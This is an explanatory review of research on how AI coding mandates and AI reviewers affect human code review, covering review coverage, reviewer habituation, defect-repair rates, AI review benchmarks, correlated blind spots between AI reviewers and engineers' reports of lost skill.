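The company's engineers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. In the table, a silent approval is a human approval with no written comment.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before the increase | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
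| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that drew a human comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, but the percentage fell because the total tripled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Reviewers seem not to have given up careful review, but to have each kept commenting on about as many pull requests as before, with no time to do more.

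Reviewers probably read at least some changes less carefully after the mandate, when each had twice as many pull requests to read and they silently approved twice as many changes, most of them longer than before. A silent approval alone doesn't show careless reading, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to criticise. Even before the mandate, half of the company's pull requests received only a silent approval.

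Reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI were as likely as the others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. The labeled pull requests may have involved harder tasks, which would also draw more discussion. Chen and Stratton's larger study of firms likewise found longer reviews and more comments after firms adopted agents, so doubling output need not thin out review at every firm as it did at this company.

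Delays peaked in 2025, when the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first commit (the first saved piece of work) to the merge. They shrank in early 2026 because the company sent a smaller share of its changes through human review and, late in the study, began to approve some automatically after an AI review. Human review itself did not get faster, since the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment still took at least 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge.

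Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that AI reviewers can create work for maintainers. GitHub released an AI reviewer in February 2025, and open-source projects that adopted it received many more pull requests at first, which raised their maintainers' workload. People later submitted fewer, while automated accounts kept submitting more. Reviews got faster for people's changes and slower for those from automated accounts. Nearly all of those accounts were bots that follow fixed rules, such as opening a pull request on a schedule, so the result may not hold for coding agents.

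*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers at a large multinational company, tested whether those who used AI for review had less difficulty with the volume of reviews. It found no evidence that AI review removes the problem. This is only weak evidence that AI review doesn't help, because developers with the most to review may be the most likely to use it.

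### What a flat revert rate can miss

At the company, reverts, which undo merged changes, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. They might have become more common if hurried reviewers had let many more serious defects through. He et al. also found that engineers who submitted an AI-labelled change were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. These engineers seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger part of their time on repairs.

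The researchers take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Engineers revert a change when it causes obvious trouble soon after release and is easy to undo. If the online shop discovered that customers could still pay twice, its engineers would probably keep the faulty fix and add a shared list of payments in a new pull request, which would leave the revert count unchanged. The count also excludes code that works but has become hard to modify, and faults that nobody has noticed yet.

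One of the company's own figures could support the opposite conclusion. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether engineers were fixing old bugs or new ones. AI tools also write more uniform pull request titles than people do, which may have made bug fixes easier to recognise.

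Two studies of public projects show how much results for reverts and repairs can differ. Both used AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests by five coding agents, mostly from the first half of 2025. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often changes were reverted within 90 days of a merge. The rate was 11.5% for changes written by people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. The other three agents did not differ clearly from people. On this evidence, agents as a group look about as reliable as people, and Codex looks much more reliable.

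In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) instead looked for later pull requests that repaired a fault in the original change. They labelled a sample of possible repairs by hand and used an AI model to judge the rest. Within 30 days, 3.68% of merged agent changes had needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of merged human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human changes. Codex, which had the lowest revert rate, had the highest repair rate of the five agents, at 5.5%.

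The two studies included somewhat different projects, and neither method is exact. Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later commits to the file that a pull request had changed most. Some of those commits may have undone a different change, and the method would miss a rewrite if the commit message did not mention undoing anything. Both studies also examined agents that AI companies have since replaced with better ones. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a low revert rate as proof that reviewers are catching defects.

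Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that 69.6% of the repairs were submitted by the same agent that wrote the faulty change. The person who approved the original change may therefore never learn what they missed.

Merging is an even weaker sign of quality, because it only shows that the change passed whatever checks the project applied. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. The checker found problems that the fixes had introduced, including a smaller number of bugs, which were often severe.

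### Reviewers who approved more as they gained experience

People may also change how they review agents' code as they see more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to follow 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on public projects. Together, these reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews in about seven months.

The researchers sorted the reviews by how many agent pull requests the reviewer had already reviewed, then divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved the pull request in 27.9% of reviews in the earliest tenth and 42.4% in the latest. In the latest tenth, they requested changes half as often, and their comments on specific lines of code were down 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

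The rise of 14.5 percentage points probably overstates the change in a typical person. Someone who submitted only ten or twenty reviews has none with a high sequence number, so the latest tenth appears to come mainly from the people who reviewed most, and they may have been more approving all along. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews avoids this problem, and by that measure approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

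Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserved more trust, which would be reasonable, especially as AI companies improved their agents during those months. A growing backlog may have pushed reviewers towards approval. Or they may have become habituated and scrutinised the code less after seeing a lot of it and finding most of it acceptable.

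The researchers favour habituation, mainly because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. But fewer comments don't necessarily mean less careful inspection, because an equally careful reviewer would also have less to write if agents made fewer mistakes. The correlation may also be partly a result of how GitHub records reviews. It counts each one as an approval, a request for changes or a comment, so a reviewer who needs fewer rounds of comments before approving will have a higher share of approvals.

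On the same projects, the approval rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so a change in size does not explain the rise. Reviewers also did not become more lenient towards everyone, since they approved a smaller share of human-written changes. A real improvement in agents would also produce this contrast.

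The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, and found that experience mattered more. This is hard to do reliably because each reviewer gains experience over time, and her later reviews are also of later agents.

The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, which is consistent with a growing backlog. But GitHub does not record when a reviewer starts reading, so the wait does not measure how long they spent on the code.

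Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of agents' code quality, so their data cannot show whether reviewers' growing trust was justified. It was justified if later approvals let through the same share of defects or a smaller one, but if the share rose, reviewers had become too lenient.

### Public projects that began to check agents' changes

Agarwal and colleagues collected the pull requests of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had merged work from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that these projects merged had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for changes written by people. This trend seems to contradict habituation, the prediction of their causal model that shallow reviews lead to shallower ones.

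The median time projects took to merge an agent's change also grew, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, though this was still much shorter than the roughly eight hours for human changes. Projects seem to have chosen which changes to review partly by risk. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without human review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

One explanation is that maintainers tried agents casually and then applied their ordinary rules to them. Other people, on projects that had always required review, may also have started using agents in the meantime. The study did not examine causes and had no comparison group of projects that never used agents.

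This trend and the one that Yu and colleagues found could both be real, although Agarwal and colleagues describe them as opposites. This trend is in review coverage, whereas the other is in what people did in the reviews that took place. If a project began to require human approval for every agent change while its reviewers gave each one less thought, coverage would rise and review depth would fall. The periods also barely overlap, since the habituation data end in July 2025, when coverage of agents' changes was only starting to improve.

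### How definitions reverse the result

Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's changes depends on who counts as the author. When an engineer asks an agent for a change and then reads the result, her reading could count as a review of someone else's code or as a check of her own work. Agarwal and colleagues grouped merged pull requests by which people took part in the review, then averaged each group's share across projects.

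| People who took part in the review | Agent changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

About 65% of agent changes received an independent human review if the agent counts as the author and the engineer who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, compared with 48% of human changes. The figure for agent changes drops to about 25% if the agent counts as a tool and the engineer as the author. The same records can therefore be used to claim either that independent review has become more common or that it has roughly halved.

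The second view is safer for catching defects. An engineer who asks an agent to stop double charges without thinking about the shop's several servers will probably overlook them again when she reads the fix. A colleague might bring a different assumption. The engineer's own review is still useful, though it cannot replace a colleague's, because she knows what she wanted, and participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues found more errors in code they had produced with AI than in code they had never seen.

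The table also gives a much higher rate of unreviewed agent changes than the 12% for February 2026, although both come from the same data. The table covers the whole period, including the early months when most agent changes went unreviewed, and it weights every project equally. The monthly figure pools all changes, so large projects dominate it.

Measured review rates also depend on which projects are included. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev and found no recorded review, by a person or by AI, for 61.4% of them. In the projects for which they also had human pull requests, 28.9% of agent changes lacked a recorded review, compared with 34.5% of human changes. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent changes and 30.8% of the human ones. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agent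 changes had no recorded review, which raised the overall figure. Other papers quote that overall figure as a sign of how lightly people check agents, but without human pull requests from the remaining projects, nobody can tell whether those projects treat agents differently or simply review very little.

Even where people took part equally often in reviews of agent and human changes, their comments differed. About 26% of their comments on agent changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human changes. Duma and colleagues call this steering and distinguish it from evaluating the code. The two can overlap, because an engineer may have found a fault by reading the code carefully before telling an agent to fix it. Still, counting every comment as evaluation will make agent changes look better reviewed than they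 are.

Researchers also disagree about how to count silent approvals. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they cannot tell whether anyone looked at it, while He and colleagues count a silent approval as a human review. Under the stricter rule, human review coverage at the company with the mandate would be about 39% before the increase and 21% after it, instead of 89% and 68%. Coverage falls under both rules, but the stricter one suggests that people were checking the code much less thoroughly even before the increase.

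Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar sensitivity when they compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, as they had in 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors seem to account for it.

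Review coverage was much lower for the 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and under 30% by 2026. Among projects that stayed active throughout, the 2026 figure was about 40%, so part of the drop came from a change in which projects were in the data.

Coverage held up better than comments did. Per thousand lines reviewed, people wrote 36% as many comments on AI-assisted changes as on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Yet the median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. A rough multiplication suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but across far more code, much like the reviewers at the company with the mandate. AI may also use more lines to do the same job, in which case comments per line would fall even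 if reviewers were just as attentive.

Some evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or code that needed more correction. Several of the other studies rely on the same dataset, AIDev, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had collected its own data.

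### Why these records measure attention and not skill

Review records show a lot about how much attention people give to code, but almost nothing about how skilled the reviewers are. For the earlier formula for escaped defects, the records provide the number of changes and the review coverage, and comments roughly indicate how often someone reads attentively. A reviewer who writes fewer comments may be in a hurry, may be reviewing better code, or may no longer notice problems.

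The three reviewers of the online shop's fix read it carefully but missed the fault, each for a different reason. The record would show all three as approving without comment, just as it would show a colleague who approved the fix without opening it.

At the company with the mandate, lack of time is the better-supported explanation for thinner review. The number of pull requests each reviewer commented on stayed level while the total rose, and a loss of skill would not by itself explain why nearly a third of changes reached no human reviewer. Reviewers could also have been losing skill. Someone who commented on three changes a month in both 2024 and 2026 may have been finding race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of two operations) in the first year and misleading variable names in the second. The comment counts would not show this change, because He and colleagues did not sort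 comments by subject.

Separating superficial review comments from substantive ones would help only a little in judging engineers' ability to review code. AI reviewers now comment on most of the company's pull requests, often before a person looks, and an engineer has no reason to point out a fault that the AI has already caught. Her comments could become more superficial even if she could still have found the fault herself.

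Tracing production failures back to the reviews that missed them would not measure reviewer skill fairly either, because it would cover only the defects that someone later found and would not show whether the reviewer had read the code. Measuring skill requires seeded defects and reviewers who have enough time to look for them.

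## What AI reviewers catch and what human expertise adds

A decline in reviewer skill would do little harm if AI caught the defects that engineers missed. Firms are already relying more on AI review, and at the company with the productivity mandate, AI reviewers came to check most pull requests. If AI reviewers are good enough, engineers may almost never need to find defects themselves.

### How many known bugs agents find

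Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 bugs from 98 public projects, to measure how well AI agents find real bugs in code review. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs, and the programmers had fixed them before merging. Reviewers had missed the other half, which were reported and fixed later. For these, the researchers found the earlier change that had last touched the lines the fix altered, then used an AI model to discard cases where that change had not caused the bug. They checked a sample of 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be genuine bugs that a reviewer could have found.

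Each agent received the project as it stood at the time, along with the change and its description, but no hint that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity. Three AI models then voted on whether any of the findings described the known bug, and their verdicts closely matched the researchers' on a sample of reviews.

The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five findings. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the tested Anthropic models from five months earlier, identified 47.7%. AI companies have released stronger models since the tests, so the figure today is probably higher.

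The agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private codebases at one large company. In the public projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the private codebases, where a reviewer more often had to know about other parts of the system. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The private codebases were also far larger, and the models could not have seen them in training. The models may have seen the public projects, including the later fixes, which could have inflated the public results. Most firms with AI mandates work on private code, so the lower figures are probably a better guide for them.

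### Which bugs agents miss

Agents found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. Their odds of finding the known bug were also about half as high in bug fixes as in new features. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent may concentrate on whether a fix works and overlook what it breaks.

The agents usually looked in the right place but often missed the bug. Across six leading models, they opened the file containing the bug in 96% of reviews and reported some problem in that file in 80%, but identified the actual bug in only 56%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the pull request's description.

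The online shop's change has several of the features that made bugs hard for agents to find. It is a bug fix, its description would say it prevents double charges, and the changed lines do not show that the shop runs on several servers. An agent might still catch the fault if the repository contained the server settings and the agent checked them. A reviewer who had worked on the payment system would already know to ask whether the fix works across several servers.

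Newer models did worse on a stricter test. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, selected 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All of them passed the tests that SWE-bench supplies, but stricter tests and a further check of the labels indicated that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could run code and write their own tests, had to accept or reject each change. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, where it does more work before answering. The two smaller models accepted about half of the wrong changes even at high effort. The models rarely rejected correct changes, doing so in 27 of 315 reviews.

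These figures may overstate how much the models missed. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs AI review on every code submission, though this result is unlikely to help sell it.

The two studies set different tasks, which helps explain why the older model appears to do better. Shen and colleagues chose faults that a set of tests had missed, and their reviewers had to reach a verdict. In CRBugBench, an agent gets credit for a correct finding even if it lists that finding fifth. At work, someone would still have to decide whether the finding was right and whether it should stop the change, which takes some of the same skill as finding the bug.

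### What the benchmarks cannot measure

CRBugBench contains only bugs that people eventually found, so an agent gets no credit for spotting a fault that nobody noticed. The benchmark cannot measure how many bugs AI reviewers would catch that people miss altogether. It also cannot measure how many of an agent's other findings were false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per review, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug.

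The benchmark also doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. Yang and colleagues state that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, but this figure follows from their decision to take half the bugs from before merging and half from after. They also found that human reviewers were better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. The way they collected the bugs may explain part of this difference. People are more likely to report a crash than untidy code, so bugs found after merging will tend to be severe.

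*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) has the opposite bias, because it measures AI reviewers against the concerns that human reviewers raised. It covers instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Three AI reviewers each reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 human concerns, and together they reproduced 6.9%. About a quarter of the human comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of the AI comments. AI reviewers commented on formatting much more often than human reviewers did.

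An AI reviewer that raised a valid concern nobody else had thought of would get no credit in this study either. Instruction files are mostly ordinary prose, so the result may not apply to bugs in code. Still, it suggests that people and AI sometimes look for different things, in which case using both would catch more than using either alone.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose a firm's changes contain 100 serious defects, of which an AI reviewer catches 72 and an attentive human reviewer catches 60. If their errors are independent, the human catches 60% of the 28 defects the AI misses, and about 11 get past both. If the human catches only defects the AI also catches, all 28 get through. The table shows what happens if the human's skill declines and she catches 45% of defects instead of 60%, as in the earlier example of the two teams.

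| Defects missed out of 100 | Human finds 60% | Human finds 45% |
|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 40 | 55 |
| AI reviewer, independent errors | 11 | 15 |
| AI reviewer, human finds only what the AI found | 28 | 28 |

The loss of skill lets 15 more defects through without the AI reviewer, but only about four more with it, if the AI and the human miss defects independently. An AI that caught 90% of defects would reduce this increase to between one and two. All these figures assume that the human reads every change attentively, which the earlier formula for escaped defects does not.

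Once a firm uses AI review, an engineer's overall detection rate is a poor guide to how much she adds. An engineer who finds 30 of 100 defects could add more than one who finds 60, if the AI misses 20 of her 30. Skill at finding defects that AI misses could therefore remain valuable even as AI gets better at everything else.

CRBugBench gives a rough idea of how much human and AI errors overlap. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so the bugs humans missed were also somewhat harder for the agent. Together, the human and AI reviews would have missed 17.9% of the bugs. At the same individual detection rates, they would have missed 14% if their errors had been independent and 28% if humans had caught only bugs that the agent also caught. The actual overlap was closer to independence, though the exact figures depend on the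 equal split between bugs that humans had caught and bugs they had missed.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

A firm might try to replace the human check with a second AI reviewer. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that the second reviewer adds little if both models learned from similar data and neither has an independent statement of what the code should do. Zietsman tested this in three small experiments. Each used five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each model reviewed every function five times.

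Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as an error in the leap-year rule, every time. The next experiment used bugs that violated the conventions of a particular industry. At first, each function's description included the convention, so Claude only had to compare it with the code. After Zietsman removed these hints, Claude still caught three of the bugs in every run and a fourth in four of five runs. It never caught the remaining bug, an incorrect method for estimating interest rates between two known points. In all five runs, it raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

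The last experiment compared four AI reviewers on rules from five industries. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer caught the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
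| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed the same two bugs, so using both would have been no better than using one. One bug swapped the fuel reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude stated the swapped values as the correct rule in every run. Adding Google's Gemini would have caught this bug. The other bug was an error in the medical codes, which no combination of the four reviewers would have caught.

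With only five bugs, the match between Claude and Codex could be a coincidence. If each had missed two bugs at random, they would have missed the same pair one time in ten. Zietsman also chose the bugs to test the hypothesis, and two of the four reviewers used Anthropic models. Newer models may have learned some of these rules. But a model can't use public data to learn a rule that exists only inside one company, and an engineer from another company would not know it either.

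The first attempt at the industry experiment suggests a partial remedy, which is for a firm to write its rules down where the AI reviewer will see them. But someone still has to know a rule and realise that it matters before writing it down. Firms that use AI to check AI also have to notice when the checking fails. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

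### Reviewing with the AI's comments in view

The calculation for two checks assumes that the human still searches the whole change, but a reviewer often sees the AI's comments before she starts. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this on 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers completed 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs seeded with defects ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. They did some reviews without help and started others from a review by OpenAI's GPT-4.

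Developers who started from the AI's review reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those working alone, but both groups found a median of 50% of the seeded defects. The extra issues were mostly minor, and independent developers rated the seeded defects as more serious. The AI's reviews had already identified 42% of the seeded defects on average, so the developers who received them added very few.

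If those developers had searched as well as they did without help, and their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have found roughly 71% of the seeded defects together with the AI. The actual result is close to what we would expect if they had found only what the AI found. The developers mostly commented on lines that the AI had already flagged, and they kept 89% of the issues it raised. They do not seem to have lost any ability in a single session, so it is more likely that the AI's comments narrowed their attention.

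The researchers wrote a review that pointed out every seeded defect and gave it to some developers as AI-generated. These developers kept nearly all of its findings and took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 for people working alone, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Even a perfect AI reviewer may therefore save little time if people check its findings properly.

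The experiment was small, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed real effects. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. A better AI reviewer would give developers more serious defects to start from, but they might search even less for the ones it missed. The researchers suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have finished their own.

Comments from other people can also usefully direct a reviewer's attention. In an earlier experiment that Tufano and colleagues describe, existing review comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that reviewed each change up front and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the up-front review, but this depended on how well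 they knew the code and how serious the change was. This finding is about what developers liked, which may differ from what helps them catch defects.

Over time, a narrower search could also weaken reviewers' skills. Agarwal and colleagues collected the views of practitioners, who expect AI help to make reviewers more effective but expect people to learn less if automation leads them to review less deeply. The same engineer could find more bugs each year with the tool while getting worse at finding them without it.

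### What experienced reviewers find

Researchers have linked reviewers' expertise to the defects that reach users. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that defects after release are more likely when reviewers have done fewer reviews or know the project less well. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) describes a study by Thongtanunam and colleagues that found more defects in parts of a system whose reviewers had little experience writing or reviewing that code. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites an older study by Porter and colleagues of formal inspections, in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found.

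These findings are mostly correlations. A project with many experienced reviewers may also have better tests and more careful authors. On the other hand, managers often assign the most complex bugs to their most experienced engineers, which could make those engineers look less effective than they are.

Human reviewers also often miss bugs, so AI has plenty of room to help. In one study that the literature review covers, between 54% and 56% of code reviews missed bugs. Slower methods have done better. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, note that Fagan's formal inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts reviews and the other counts errors.

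The kind of experience a reviewer has may matter more than the number of years. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, years of experience did not predict who found the seeded defects, though more experienced developers were slightly more confident in their reviews. The researchers chose small programs that any seasoned developer could understand, so knowing a particular system gave no advantage.

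In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code containing security flaws. One flaw was the use of MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break. Several developers who caught it said they already knew about the problem. Developers with more practice, by any of five measures, were more likely to catch it. For another flaw, only practice in coding, not in reviewing, was clearly related to finding it. This gives some support to the view that people need to write code to review it well, but the evidence comes from one flaw, and better engineers may do more coding.

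AI reviewers are strongest at general knowledge of this kind, since the weakness of MD5 and the leap-year rule are both well documented. They have more trouble with facts about one company's system. If that pattern holds, a team that uses AI review may lose more from comprehension debt than from forgetting common types of bug. But human reviewers would still need enough general skill to see why a fact such as the number of servers matters.

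Reviewers can miss a defect even when they know how to find it. In the experiment reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), developers reviewed code containing a security flaw. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code was vulnerable and asked them to look again. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that developers in this experiment often missed an easy and well-known flaw, but many found it after the warning. Those developers had the skill but had not been looking for that kind of problem. Those who still missed it after the warning are more likely to have lacked the skill or knowledge.

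### Who checks AI-written code

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, meaning they describe a program to an AI and judge the result mainly by running it. A third were professional developers, a third novices, and the rest had no programming training. The groups had similar opinions of AI-written code and recognised that it could look correct but have deeper problems.

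The groups differed more in what they did about it. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-written code before using it, and only people without training said they never did. The untrained group was also the most likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code. But the groups did not clearly differ in whether they reported testing or reviewing AI-written code carefully.

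Fawzy and colleagues then adjusted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it, and how many hours they spent coding independently. After this adjustment, being a professional no longer predicted more checking, but independent coding hours did. Each step up the scale of independent coding hours was associated with 15% higher odds of checking more often (plausible range 1% to 31%). People who coded more independently were also less likely to respond to an error by just prompting the AI again.

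A target for AI-written code would reduce independent coding, so this result fits the concern about mandates. It could also arise because cautious people both check more and prefer to write their own code. The survey relied on self-reports, and it measured how often people checked but not whether they found errors.

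## What engineers report and what production failures show

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask working engineers whether they still check AI-written code and whether they feel their skills slipping. The answers are useful evidence of what engineers do but weaker evidence of their skill, because people cannot report faults they failed to notice. Production failures reveal some of those faults, but outsiders seldom learn enough about a failure to tell whether a better reviewer would have prevented it.

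### What reviewers say they ask of AI-written changes

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, researchers at the University of Saskatchewan surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had code review experience. About 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests written largely by AI. A similar share said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written pull requests like these became common in their projects.

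The researchers asked how likely people were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 52% | 20% |
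| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The question about AI always came second and referred specifically to explanation from a human, which may have exaggerated the gaps. Still, these reviewers do not regard passing tests as enough, least of all when an agent's change is described as reorganising code without altering its behaviour. People with many years of review experience were no more suspicious of AI-written changes than people with few.

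Of the 200 people who gave a substantive answer about how their habits had changed, 125 described checking more actively. Some now run AI-written changes on their own machines. One now reads new tests closely instead of glancing over them, because AI can produce many tests that make coverage look perfect but miss important cases.

This is hard to reconcile with the records Yu and colleagues studied, in which reviewers approved more agent changes and commented less as they gained experience. Those records end in July 2025, and reviewers may have become stricter since. People may also have described their more careful reviews when asked about their habits. But a reviewer can demand more of a change and still read less of it. In the survey, 67% wanted tests to pass before they would start reviewing an AI-written change, and 57% wanted a clear description. An agent can supply both, as it would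 for the online shop's faulty fix, but the reviewer would not learn from either that the shop runs on several servers.

The survey also suggests that juniors may be learning less from review. Among 195 people who described how their communication had changed, 28% said they had become more direct or did less teaching when they reviewed AI-written code. One reviewer had stopped writing "long educational comments" on changes that looked like unedited AI output. A junior who submits such changes could therefore miss both the practice of writing the code and the explanation of what was wrong with it. Many reviewers said they were still willing to teach people who had visibly put in effort, so a junior who can explain her agent's change may lose much less.

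The researchers looked for reviewers on public projects, including some known to receive agents' pull requests, and also advertised on LinkedIn, so the respondents were not a random sample. They found nearly 3,900 public email addresses but received 261 responses, 22 of which they excluded. People with strong feelings about AI-written code may have been more likely to reply.

### Engineers who feel they are losing skill

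Online discussions contain much blunter complaints. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. "AI slop" is a common name for low-quality AI-generated content that looks competent and takes little effort to make. Claude Code labelled the posts by topic, and one of the researchers checked every label and changed 234.

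Several posters described reviewers who had run out of time. One team of six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day. If they shared these evenly, each had about 25 a week, whereas the median Google developer reviewed four a week in 2018. Another poster felt like the first person to look at the code, so the engineer who submitted it had probably not read it. A third asked the people who had submitted a change whether they knew what their code did. They didn't, and the change was not approved.

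One commenter described a "Catch-22" in which using AI well takes an experienced engineer, but people become experienced by working without AI doing everything for them. The commenter offered this as an argument, without measurements, but the Trio experiment supports the same worry about skill formation.

The study cannot show how common any of these experiences are. Baltes and colleagues found the discussions by searching for the phrase "ai slop", which people who are happy with their coding tools have little reason to use. They also dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. The posts date from 2025, so many of the complaints about poor output concern weaker models than engineers use now. Newer models may have made the reviewing problem better or worse, since they make fewer mistakes but also produce more code.

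Mandates come up in these complaints too. In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, developers who use AI at work say they are becoming less able to do their jobs. One developer's employer wanted agents to make broad changes across its codebase, and the developer saw "no way to evaluate" whether so much code was well written or secure. That developer might still be able to judge a smaller change.

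*Stack Underflow*, an essay in The New Atlantis by a software engineer at a large technology company, gives a more specific account of lost skill. After more than a decade of coding, the engineer got stuck almost at once on a practice test. The problem was simple, and the engineer could have taught someone else the solution, but could no longer write the Java code for a tree, a basic way of organising data.

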